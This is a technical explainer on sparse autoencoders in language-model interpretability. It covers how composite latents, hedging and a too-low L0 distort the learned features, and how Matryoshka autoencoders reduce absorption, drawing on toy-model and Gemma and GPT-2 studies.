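Greater width favors merging because combined concepts require more latents. A lower L0 also favors it because separate concepts require more latents to fire at once. With three colors and three shapes, if only one latent may fire, the six separate latents can reconstruct the color or the shape but not both, which leaves half of the activation's squared length unexplained. The nine combined latents can reconstruct both, so they have the better sparsity-reconstruction frontier.

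But the combined dictionary has no latent for blue. The best single detector of blue is one of the three blue-shape latents. It fires only on blue objects, but it misses two-thirds of them if the shapes are equally common. Zeroing it to remove the color also removes the shape.

Absorption doesn't require the extra latents. Because "short" implies "starts with S", there are only two cases, "short" itself and other S words, and two latents can cover them with one firing each. Two independent concepts produce three cases (the first alone, the second alone, and both), so covering each case with one firing takes three latents. If objects could also lack a color or a shape, the nine combined latents would become fifteen.

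### When the saving exceeds the cost

The extra latents could have represented something else. The LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) considers an autoencoder with three latents and three features to represent, two common and one rare. The autoencoder can give each feature its own latent, or it can drop the rare feature and use the third latent for the combination of the two common ones.

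Till made the argument for an L1 penalty, but the arithmetic is simpler for L0. Let the two common features occur together on a share $p_{12}$ of tokens and the rare one on a share $p_3$, all at strength 1. Merging lowers the penalty by $\lambda p_{12}$ per token. Dropping the rare feature adds a squared error of 1 wherever it occurs, but also saves the firing. Merging therefore lowers the total loss if

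$$\lambda\, p_{12} > (1 - \lambda)\, p_3$$

The combination must be more than nine times as common as the rare feature at $\lambda = 0.1$, but only about 2.3 times as common at $\lambda = 0.3$. A tighter limit can thus both produce a composite latent and remove a rare feature from the dictionary. More width doesn't necessarily bring the rare feature back because, as Till pointed out, the autoencoder might use a fourth latent for the same two features in a different proportion.

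A single latent fixes the ratio between the strengths of the concepts it merges. As with absorption, this leaves some reconstruction error when those strengths vary independently. Merging improves the training objective only if the benefit of activating fewer latents outweighs that error.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sparse sums of true features whose strengths vary freely in every combination. They prove that any dictionary that reconstructs all such activations exactly must use at least as many latents per activation as the activation has features, and that a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. Merging can therefore reduce the number of active latents without adding error only if strengths are tied together or some combinations never occur. Trained autoencoders reconstruct only approximately,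 so they can still merge concepts where the added error is small.

Peng and colleagues compare a composite latent to the invented word "sidewalktree". Someone who sees the same tree beside the same sidewalk every day would find the word useful, but to describe a tree anywhere else, they would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. A merged latent therefore becomes less useful as its two concepts occur apart more often.

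Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on artificial data in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, and a small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, along two perpendicular lines. Most of the ReLU autoencoders they trained on the compressed data learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of features, instead of the original directions.

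This evidence is weaker than it seems. The data had two pairs of concepts, so using one latent per combination took four latents, the same number as using one per concept. In one version of the data, the concepts' strengths were also always equal. A reader pointed out that every activation then lay exactly on a diagonal, and Anders agreed that the true features of those data weren't the intended ones.

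In another version, the strengths varied independently. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty per input is 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the original directions, but two latents fire either way. The result therefore shows a bias of the L1 penalty and is only weak evidence about designs that limit L0.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. The same calculation now favors the original directions over combinations, at 0.63 against 0.77, but some autoencoders still learned combinations, so training evidently doesn't always find the dictionary with the lowest loss. The researchers expected less merging with larger sets, because with $n$ features in each set, any one combination occurs on only one input in $n^2$.

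### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composite latents in a real model, GPT-2 small. They started with a sparse autoencoder that had 49,152 latents and reconstructed activations from layer 8. They then trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as one input. The meta-autoencoder had only 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and about four were active for each direction.

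A meta-autoencoder with fewer meta-latents than the first autoencoder has latents can't use a separate meta-latent for each latent's direction, so it has to build the directions from parts that many of them share. For example, if the first autoencoder had nine latents for colored shapes, a meta-autoencoder with six meta-latents could rebuild all nine directions from three colors and three shapes.

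The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

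Across the whole dictionary, the meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The decoder directions therefore share a lot of structure, though almost half of their variance remains unexplained.

To check that the parts made sense, the researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

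The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from smaller ordinary autoencoders and retrained the encoder, the meta-autoencoder's reconstructions were only slightly worse. So directions that the wide dictionary combines often have their own latents in a narrow one, as we would expect from the arithmetic of colors and shapes.

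Leask and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment called stitching, in which they replaced groups of latents in a smaller autoencoder with the most similar latents from a larger one. This almost always lowered L0, and some of the new latents resembled several of the old ones. According to the paper's main text, reconstruction improved on average, but according to an appendix it generally worsened, so only the drop in L0 is clear.

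Only some of these latents resemble "blue square". Einstein was a scientist born in Germany, so the concept of Einstein implies the other two concepts, and a latent that includes all three is closer to absorption. Rugby and Ireland can occur apart, as can Android and Californian cities, so these pairs are better candidates for merging.

### Does a lower L0 cause more merging?

Peng and colleagues varied both width and L0. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and followed the latents for words starting with "a" and for two-letter beginnings such as "ab":

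| Width | $k$ | Share of "ab" words on which the "a" latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% |

At the middle width, a separate latent covered the "ab" words, and its direction mixed "ab" and "a". At the largest width, "a" and "ab" had separate latents that could fire together. The dip at middle widths disappeared when the researchers raised $k$ in the narrower autoencoders to match the widest, so the low $k$ seems to have caused most of it. This is the most direct evidence here that a low L0 produces combined directions. However, "ab" implies "a", so the result doesn't show that independent concepts also merge.

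Peng and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Leask and colleagues, who concluded that larger dictionaries contain more compositions. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent autoencoder had close matches in every wider one, and they expect composite latents to split into separate latents as width grows. L0 may explain the difference. In Leask and colleagues' autoencoders, it stayed between 42 and 44 as width rose from 3,072 to 98,304, the condition that favors merging. Peng and colleagues raised $k$ along with width in their main experiments. They also studied embeddings rather than a language model's activations, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

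*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) is also consistent with the idea that L0 matters. It finds that an autoencoder mixes correlated features if its L0 is too low, and that the L0 of most commonly used autoencoders is too low.

### A merged latent or a real feature?

A language model may use a direction even if that direction breaks into parts. For example, a model could have an Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those for physics and Germany, because the overlap would let later layers process Einstein much like other German physicists. A meta-autoencoder would find shared parts in this case too. It has a sparsity limit as well, so its meta-latents may also merge separate concepts.

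Researchers had already disagreed about how to interpret latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for "the" in mathematical prose in a small autoencoder. In a larger one, they found separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the true features might be even more specific. Till thought it more likely that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topic, and that the autoencoder combines them.

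The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure merging. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) used a meta-autoencoder to calculate a composition rate for autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 70, a penalty on similar decoder directions lowered the rate by 15%. But such a penalty removes shared components whether they come from merging or from the model, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean the latents are closer to the model's features.

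Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, ran a rough test of this question by training autoencoders on GPT-2 large with a penalty on directions that a meta-autoencoder could easily rebuild. If decomposable directions were all artifacts, removing them should make latents more independent and easier to interpret. With a moderate penalty, the average correlation between latents' firings fell by 7.5% and an automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but squared error rose by 9.3%. With the strongest penalty, the average correlation rose by about 3% and the error by 13% to 20%.

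Levinson's explanation is that a strong penalty forces apart directions that really share structure. The penalty may also just disrupt training. Evidence for even the moderate penalty is mixed, since only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher with it. In one showcased example, a latent for the word "too" split into one for "excessively" and one for "also". The original scored 0.73, while its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson also accepts that a latent for Einstein may be justified.

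Examining the model as well as the dictionary would give better evidence. Till suggested checking whether a combined direction is roughly the sum of its parts. For "blue square", nothing should remain after subtracting blue and square. If something remains in the Einstein direction, researchers could add or remove only that remainder and see whether the model's predictions about Einstein change. A specific effect, such as a change in the probability of "relativity" but not of other physics terms, would suggest a real feature.

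Researchers can also measure the strengths of the blue and square components separately on every token where the composite latent fires. If the two vary independently, the model represents two quantities and the latent forces them into a fixed ratio. A constant ratio would be compatible with a single feature, but it could also arise because the training text pairs the concepts that way, so the test needs unusual texts that separate them.

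Researchers can also relax the sparsity limit. A latent that exists only to save firings should split into separate latents when more can fire, while a real feature should remain. Peng and colleagues found some sign of this in their latents for words starting with "a". The median cosine similarity between these latents fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, where $k$ was also twice as high. In a cluster that Anthropic found in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, latents for San Francisco landmarks such as Alcatraz lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues predict that a looser limit would give San Francisco its own latent and make the landmarks' directions much less alike.

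## What happens when fewer latents may fire than there are features present?

When an autoencoder can't represent every feature on a token, squared error is lowest if the latents that fire also include part of the features that tend to accompany their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this fault hedging. It turns latents into mixtures of correlated features, and it can occur because the autoencoder has too few latents or because its L0 is too low. When L0 is too low, a mixed dictionary ranks above the correct one on the usual frontier plot.

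### Guessing at a missing feature

Suppose features 0 and 1 have perpendicular unit directions $f_0$ and $f_1$, and each has strength 1 when present. One latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present and reconstructs it correctly. No latent can fire for feature 0, but the constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ supplies feature 0's average strength, $P(0)$, on every token.

Now let the latent's decoder direction include an amount $c$ of $f_0$. Whenever feature 1 is present, the reconstruction then contains $P(0) + c$ of $f_0$. On those tokens, the average squared error along $f_0$ is

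$$P(0 \mid 1)\,\big(1 - P(0) - c\big)^2 + \big(1 - P(0 \mid 1)\big)\,\big(P(0) + c\big)^2$$

where $P(0 \mid 1)$ is the share of feature 1's tokens that also contain feature 0. The error is lowest when the reconstruction contains exactly that share of $f_0$, which requires

$$c = P(0 \mid 1) - P(0)$$

If feature 0 is present on 40% of all tokens, the results are as follows:

| $P(0 \mid 1)$ | Best $c$ | Error with $c = 0$ | Error with the best $c$ |
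|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

A positive correlation between the two features adds some of feature 0's direction to the latent, and a negative correlation subtracts some of it. The latent keeps the right direction only when the two features are independent.

The calculation assumes that no other latent supplies any of $f_0$, that mixing doesn't change when the latent fires, and that the offset stays at $P(0)$. If training could adjust the offset, it would settle at feature 0's average on tokens without feature 1, and the best $c$ would have the same sign but be larger. The calculation has no sparsity penalty, so the mixing comes entirely from the squared error.

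### Too few latents

Chanin and colleagues showed the effect of width with autoencoders that had a single latent and an L1 penalty. Their artificial activations contained two perpendicular features. The main one was present on 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how often the second occurred with and without it:

| Second feature, when the main one is present | Second feature, when it is absent | What the latent learned |
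|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The main feature only |
| 20% | 0% | The main feature plus some of the second |
| 20% | 10% | The same with a weak penalty, the main feature only with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | The main feature minus some of the second |

When the features were independent, the offset learned the second feature at a strength of 0.2, its average. When the second feature occurred only with the main one, the latent's cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the main one. The calculation above gives 0.15, or 0.20 with an adjustable offset. The trained latent probably includes more of the second feature because its encoder also mixes the features, which makes the latent fire more strongly when both are present.

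A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only in the third case. There, a latent that includes some of the second feature also fires on inputs that contain the second feature alone, and the penalty discourages those extra firings. In the second and fourth cases, mixing adds no firings, so the penalty does nothing to prevent it. Adding a second latent let the autoencoder recover both features in the third and fourth cases, despite their correlation. But in the second case, where one feature implies the other, a second latent leads to absorption.

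Hedging occurs when a feature has no latent, so making an autoencoder wider reduces hedging, although it worsens absorption. Unlike absorption, hedging requires only a correlation between features. Making an autoencoder narrower to reduce absorption tends to increase hedging, which also affects the narrow inner levels of Matryoshka autoencoders.

A language model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents, and most of its features are correlated with others, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in practice. To measure it, they added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had been standing in for a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that component. The hedging degree measures this change:

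$$h = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big( \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{new}}(\delta_i) \rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{random}}(\delta_i) \rVert \Big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of old latents, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between decoder direction $i$ in the extended autoencoder and in the copy. The first term is the length of $\delta_i$'s projection onto the span of the new latents' decoder directions. The second term is the same quantity for 64 random directions, subtracted to remove what chance would produce.

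On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. In a case study, the researchers added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192. The new latent fired on stylesheet references in web page code. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. This fits the explanation, since the two features often occur together.

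Chanin and colleagues also varied L0 from about 5 to 200. Very low values increased the hedging degree of BatchTopK autoencoders, but far less than narrow widths did. However, this test is poorly suited to detecting the effects of L0. It adds latents without changing how many may fire, so any mixing caused by a low L0 should remain afterward and not be counted.

### Too low an L0

Even if every feature has a latent, a limit on L0 can force some of those latents to stay off when their features are present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the consequences, mainly with BatchTopK autoencoders, on artificial data with a known true L0 (the average number of features present per input).

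Their smaller toy model has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are not correlated with one another. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder recovered all five features. The researchers then started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each took in some of feature 0 but none of one another. With negative correlations instead, the same four latents each took in a negative amount of feature 0.

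The mixing increased with the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero. Mixing also increased as L0 fell, and at an L0 below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. The same pattern appeared when the features' directions overlapped slightly, as they would in superposition.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Using this latent to steer a model toward French poetry would also push the activation away from Harry Potter, and the opposite of a feature's direction may not represent anything. The researchers suspect such mixtures help explain the disappointing results of steering with autoencoders, but they did not test this.

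The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in a space of 100 dimensions, with randomly generated correlations. The most common feature is present on about 35% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 is 11. Autoencoders with 50 latents gave these results:

| L0 | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are the worst |
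| 11 | Every latent matches one feature |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others mix features |

Common features were also learned worst in a third toy model, from the post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*. This toy model has 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, and feature 0 is positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the autoencoder mixed feature 0 into the other latents instead of learning a separate latent for it. At an L0 of 3, the latents for the ten or so most common features no longer matched those features.

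### Why training moves away from the correct features

*Sparse but Wrong* includes two theorems about this effect. Both assume perpendicular features with positive strengths, one latent per feature, encoder weights equal to the decoder directions, and no constant offsets. In the simpler theorem, there are two features but only one latent may fire at a time. If the features ever occur together, the autoencoder with the lowest average squared error mixes them.

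The other theorem covers any number of features and a limit of $K$ active latents. It starts from the correct dictionary and supposes that latent $i$ sometimes fires on inputs where feature $j$ is present but latent $j$ is not among the top $K$. Call this event $A$. Now tilt latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$, so that its direction becomes $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, rescaled to length 1. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the slope of the average squared error is

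$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,]$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. When $A$ occurs, the tilt lets latent $i$ reconstruct a little of the missing feature, which reduces the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs the tilt can add error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. A slight tilt therefore always helps. The correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum, which explains why training left it in the five-feature experiment. Event $A$ must occur whenever some inputs contain more than $K$ features.

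These theorems don't explain negative mixing, although a remark in the paper suggests that they do. Strengths are positive, so the slope always favors adding some of feature $j$, no matter how rarely the two features occur together. But in the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively.

The difference probably comes from the constant offsets, which the theorems leave out. Without an offset, the earlier calculation gives $c = P(0 \mid 1)$, which can't be negative. When an offset already supplies the average, the latent only has to add $P(0 \mid 1) - P(0)$, which can be positive or negative.

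### Why a frontier plot rejects the correct dictionary

To see how hedging scores on the standard plot, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder for the 50-feature toy model by hand, using the true features as its encoder weights and decoder directions. They compared it with the autoencoder they had trained, with both at an L0 of 5. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had an error of 4.88.

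The correct features reconstruct the input poorly because an average input contains 11 of them and only five can appear in the reconstruction. According to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post that accompanied the paper, the features' strengths are all close to 1. Leaving out six therefore adds about 6 to the squared error, or somewhat less if they are the weakest six. A mixed latent can reconstruct parts of several features with one firing.

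The comparison slightly overstates the error of the correct features, because the hand-built autoencoder has constant offsets of zero. Offsets that supplied the average of the omitted features would lower that error by less than 1, by a rough estimate, so more than half of the gap would remain.

The result is similar in the 20-feature toy model. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 4 learned the wrong latents, yet its squared error was 0.42, compared with 0.53 for one trained at the correct L0 of 5 and then limited to four active latents.

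On a plot of error against L0, the trained autoencoders had lower error than the true features at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents bore almost no relation to the true features. A training method that always recovered a model's true features would therefore look worse than existing methods at low L0, and researchers who relied on the plot would reject it.

This objection is stronger than the one about an autoencoder with infinite width, which nobody could train. In the toy models, ordinary training at realistic widths reliably produces a wrong dictionary. But this happens only when the autoencoder's L0 is below the true L0, so the objection's importance for published comparisons depends on the true L0 of language models. The BatchTopK comparisons of 2024, for example, all used an L0 of 64 or less.

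### Why too high is easier to undo than too low

Above the true L0, the autoencoder can represent every feature present, but the correct dictionary is no longer the only one that reconstructs well. For example, latents with the directions $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ add up to a multiple of $f_1$ when they fire equally. If one extra latent can fire, the two together can reconstruct feature 1 perfectly, although neither has its direction. So the squared error does not favor a single latent for feature 1.

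*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports results that fit this explanation. When the true L0 was 5, an autoencoder with an L0 of 6 had slightly wrong latents, and one with an L0 of 8 had mostly wrong latents. The latents did not systematically mix in correlated features at either value. Rare features were affected most, the reverse of what happens when L0 is too low.

An L0 that is too high is also easier to correct with further training than one that is too low. In the 50-feature toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps, then trained for another 5,000 steps at 11. An autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

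They think that a low L0 leaves the autoencoder in a local minimum. Training at a low L0 pushes latents into mixtures, and small changes to those mixtures may not help even after the limit is raised. Training at a high L0 allows wrong latents but does not favor them, so they are easier to correct when the limit is lowered. The experiment shows that the damage from a low L0 is harder to undo but does not show that it is permanent, because the low-L0 autoencoder might have recovered with more than 5,000 steps at the correct value.

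Training with both too few and too many active latents may avoid the need to know the true L0. In the post's 20-feature toy model, the training loss was a weighted sum of the squared reconstruction errors from the two cases. With the right weighting, the autoencoder recovered every feature. Some hedging remained with the wrong weighting, so the method requires choosing the right weights instead of the right L0.

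### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that they could measure without knowing the features. If many latents have taken in some of the same feature, their decoder directions should be more alike. They therefore averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

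$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

For example, suppose the true features are perpendicular and two latents each contain some of feature $g$, with cosine similarities to it of 0.2 and −0.3. Their similarity to each other is then −0.06, which adds 0.06 to the sum, whereas correct latents would add nothing.

In the 50-feature toy model, this measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the researchers represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap. JumpReLU autoencoders, which tend to settle near the true L0 on their own, gave broadly the same result.

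The researchers then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, a small open model from Meta. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens and used three random seeds for each L0. They also ran k-sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks.

On Llama-3.2-1b, decoder similarity had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On Gemma-2-2b, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher values, which included the minimum. In both models, the steep rise began as L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance also peaked at about 200. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 1 billion training tokens, BatchTopK autoencoders again had their lowest decoder similarity at an L0 of around 200.

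For layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how strongly ordinary activations point along each decoder direction. If latents mix parts of many features, a typical activation should point noticeably along or against most decoder directions. The values were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much closer to zero at 200. At 750, most were closer to zero still, but a separate group was very large. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, because a BatchTopK autoencoder applies the same threshold to all of them, in which case no single L0 would be right for every latent.

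They recommend decoder similarity mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, since the minimum can be too broad to identify an exact L0. It also matched probing performance less well at high L0, and it requires training many autoencoders, because automatically adjusting L0 during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They think it would be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labeled probing tasks may not exist.

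The measure also relies on true features having nearly perpendicular directions. If related concepts such as Einstein and physics have overlapping directions in a language model, a correct dictionary would have some similarity too, and the lowest value wouldn't necessarily be the best. Similarity could also rise at low L0 because of absorption or composite latents, both of which make decoder directions share components. High similarity is therefore evidence of a problem with the directions, but not of hedging specifically.

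### Do most published autoencoders have too low an L0?

*Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most open sparse autoencoders let too few latents fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined those listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, whose L0 was also recorded in SAELens, a software library. Most had an L0 below 100, while the researchers estimate that the correct value for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is about 200 to 250.

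This estimate comes from a few layers of small models, but the survey covers autoencoders for many models, layers and widths. The best L0 should be lower for narrower autoencoders, as the paper's experiments show. When the researchers gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50-feature toy model, its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present on an input. Even at that L0, the latents hedged because the autoencoder was so narrow. An L0 of 200 at a width of 32,768 is therefore weak evidence of the right L0 at a width of 4,096.

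Experiments on larger artificial data also suggest that the best L0 can be lower than the number of features present. The standard model in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34. Most of the autoencoders, which had 4,096 latents, seemed to work best at an L0 of 25. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, as in Gemma Scope, so the best value depends partly on whether a user cares more about missed cases or false alarms.

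The peak in probing performance is weaker evidence for the estimate than it seems. A probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so probing doesn't penalize latents that fire too often, as Chanin points out. On artificial data, he found that decoder directions still matched the true features well at high L0, even after the latents had begun to fire less accurately. An L0 of 200 may therefore be good for directions but too high for using single latents as detectors. In Gemma Scope, for example, the first-letter latents were on average most accurate at an L0 of 100 or less.

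The agreement between probing and decoder similarity also depends on reading the similarity curve at its elbow rather than its minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was elsewhere in the flat region, and deciding where the elbow begins is partly a matter of judgment.

It is also unclear whether a language model has a single true L0. The toy features are easy to count because each is either absent or present at a strength close to 1. A real activation may contain many faint features, and the count would then depend on how strong a feature must be to matter. In a discussion below *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked about models with almost infinitely many features of decreasing importance. One of the post's authors replied that "hopefully" only a small number would be active on any given input, but nobody has shown this.

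Toy experiments, a theorem and measurements on two language models provide good evidence that a very low L0 damages decoder directions. The explanation applies to any design that limits how many latents fire. Many published autoencoders, especially wide ones with an L0 of a few dozen, therefore probably contain mixed latents that a higher L0 would reduce. The evidence doesn't show that 200 is the right L0 in general, or that raising L0 that far would make individual latents more useful.

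## How do Matryoshka autoencoders work, and why do they reconstruct less well?

During training, a Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs each activation several times, first from a small set of latents and then from larger sets that contain the smaller ones, like nested Russian dolls. The small sets lack the more specific latents added later, so their error rises when a general latent fails to fire where it should. This removes most absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse at a given L0. Part of the difference arises because absorption and merging would have improved reconstruction at that L0. The rest is a real disadvantage of the design, because the same latents have to work well in the small sets as well as in the full autoencoder.

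### Two independent origins

Noa Nabeshima and a group led by Bart Bussmann developed the design independently and published it under the same name, about a week apart, in December 2024. Both adapted an idea from Kusupati and colleagues, who trained embeddings so that the first part of each vector would also be useful by itself.

Nabeshima drew the sizes of the nested sets at random in each training step and tested the design on a small language model trained on children's stories. Bussmann's group fixed the sizes in advance and worked with Gemma-2-2B. Nabeshima and Bussmann then wrote *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* with Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda.

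### The nested loss

Choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the full width $M$. The first $m_j$ latents form level $j$, and their reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_j = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_{m_j} d_{m_j}$$

As before, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the constant offset. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the levels:

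$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is TopK's auxiliary loss for dead latents, and $\alpha$ is its weight. With a single level, the total loss is that of an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder.

The main experiments on Gemma-2-2B used five levels:

| Level | Latents in the level | New latents | Errors that the new latents affect |
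|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 2 | 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 3 | 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 4 | 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

With an L0 of 40 and a batch of 2,048 tokens, one training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 pre-activations for every token.
2. BatchTopK keeps the 81,920 largest in the batch, an average of 40 per token, and sets the rest to zero. It does this once for the whole dictionary, with no separate limit for each level.
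3. Starting from the offset, the decoder adds the contributions of the first 2,048 latents and records the squared error. It then adds the next 4,096 latents, records the error again, and continues until it has used all five groups.
4. The training software sums the five errors and the auxiliary loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

A latent has the same value and decoder direction in every level that includes it. After training, a user can run only the first few levels to get a smaller dictionary. The five levels made training about 50% slower.

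### Why a gap is no longer free

Consider again the general feature "starts with S", with direction $g$, and the specific feature "short", with direction $s$. The general feature is present on 10% of tokens and the specific one on 2%, always together with the general one. Both have strength 1. Suppose the inner level contains only the general latent and the full autoencoder contains both.

| | Inner error on "short" | Average inner error | Average full-size error | L0 of the pair |
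|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Absorption | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the latents are separate, the general latent fires on "short" and the inner reconstruction lacks only $s$. After absorption, the general latent does not fire, so the inner reconstruction lacks $g$ as well.

An ordinary autoencoder has no inner error, so absorption lowers its loss under any sparsity penalty. In the nested version, absorption adds 0.02 to the error and saves 0.02 firings, so with a penalty of $\lambda$ per firing, it lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is above 1. At that penalty, firing a latent for a feature of strength 1 would add more to the loss than it removes. Under BatchTopK, the general latent's extra firing displaces another latent instead of incurring a penalty. Absorption then helps only if the displaced latent would have reduced the error by more than the general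 latent does in the inner level, which is unlikely because BatchTopK discards the weakest latents first.

The same reasoning applies to composite latents. An inner level with only six latents does best with one for each color and one for each shape. A later latent for "blue square" could reduce the number of active latents only if the latents for blue and square stayed off, and keeping them off would add 2 to the inner level's error on every blue square.

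This protection works only if a level boundary separates the general latent from the specific one. If both are in the first level, the loss discourages absorption no more than it does in an ordinary autoencoder. The loss also doesn't guarantee that general latents come first. Training favors whatever reduces the squared error most, and a feature's contribution to that error grows with the square of its strength. For example, a general feature with strength 2 on 30% of tokens contributes 1.2 to the average squared length of the activations, while a specific feature with strength 10 on 15% of tokens contributes 15, so the specific feature would probably get the place in the inner level. Nobody has shown how often this happens in language models.

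### Toy data and children's stories

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* first tests the design on artificial data whose features form a known tree, in which a child feature can be present only if its parent is. Each feature has its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and an average input contains about 1.2 features. The researchers trained an ordinary ReLU autoencoder and a Matryoshka one, both with 20 latents, one for each feature. In the ordinary autoencoder, parent latents stopped firing whenever one of their children fired. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true features except for small overlaps. In some of Nabeshima's early runs, one or a few latents remained wrong.

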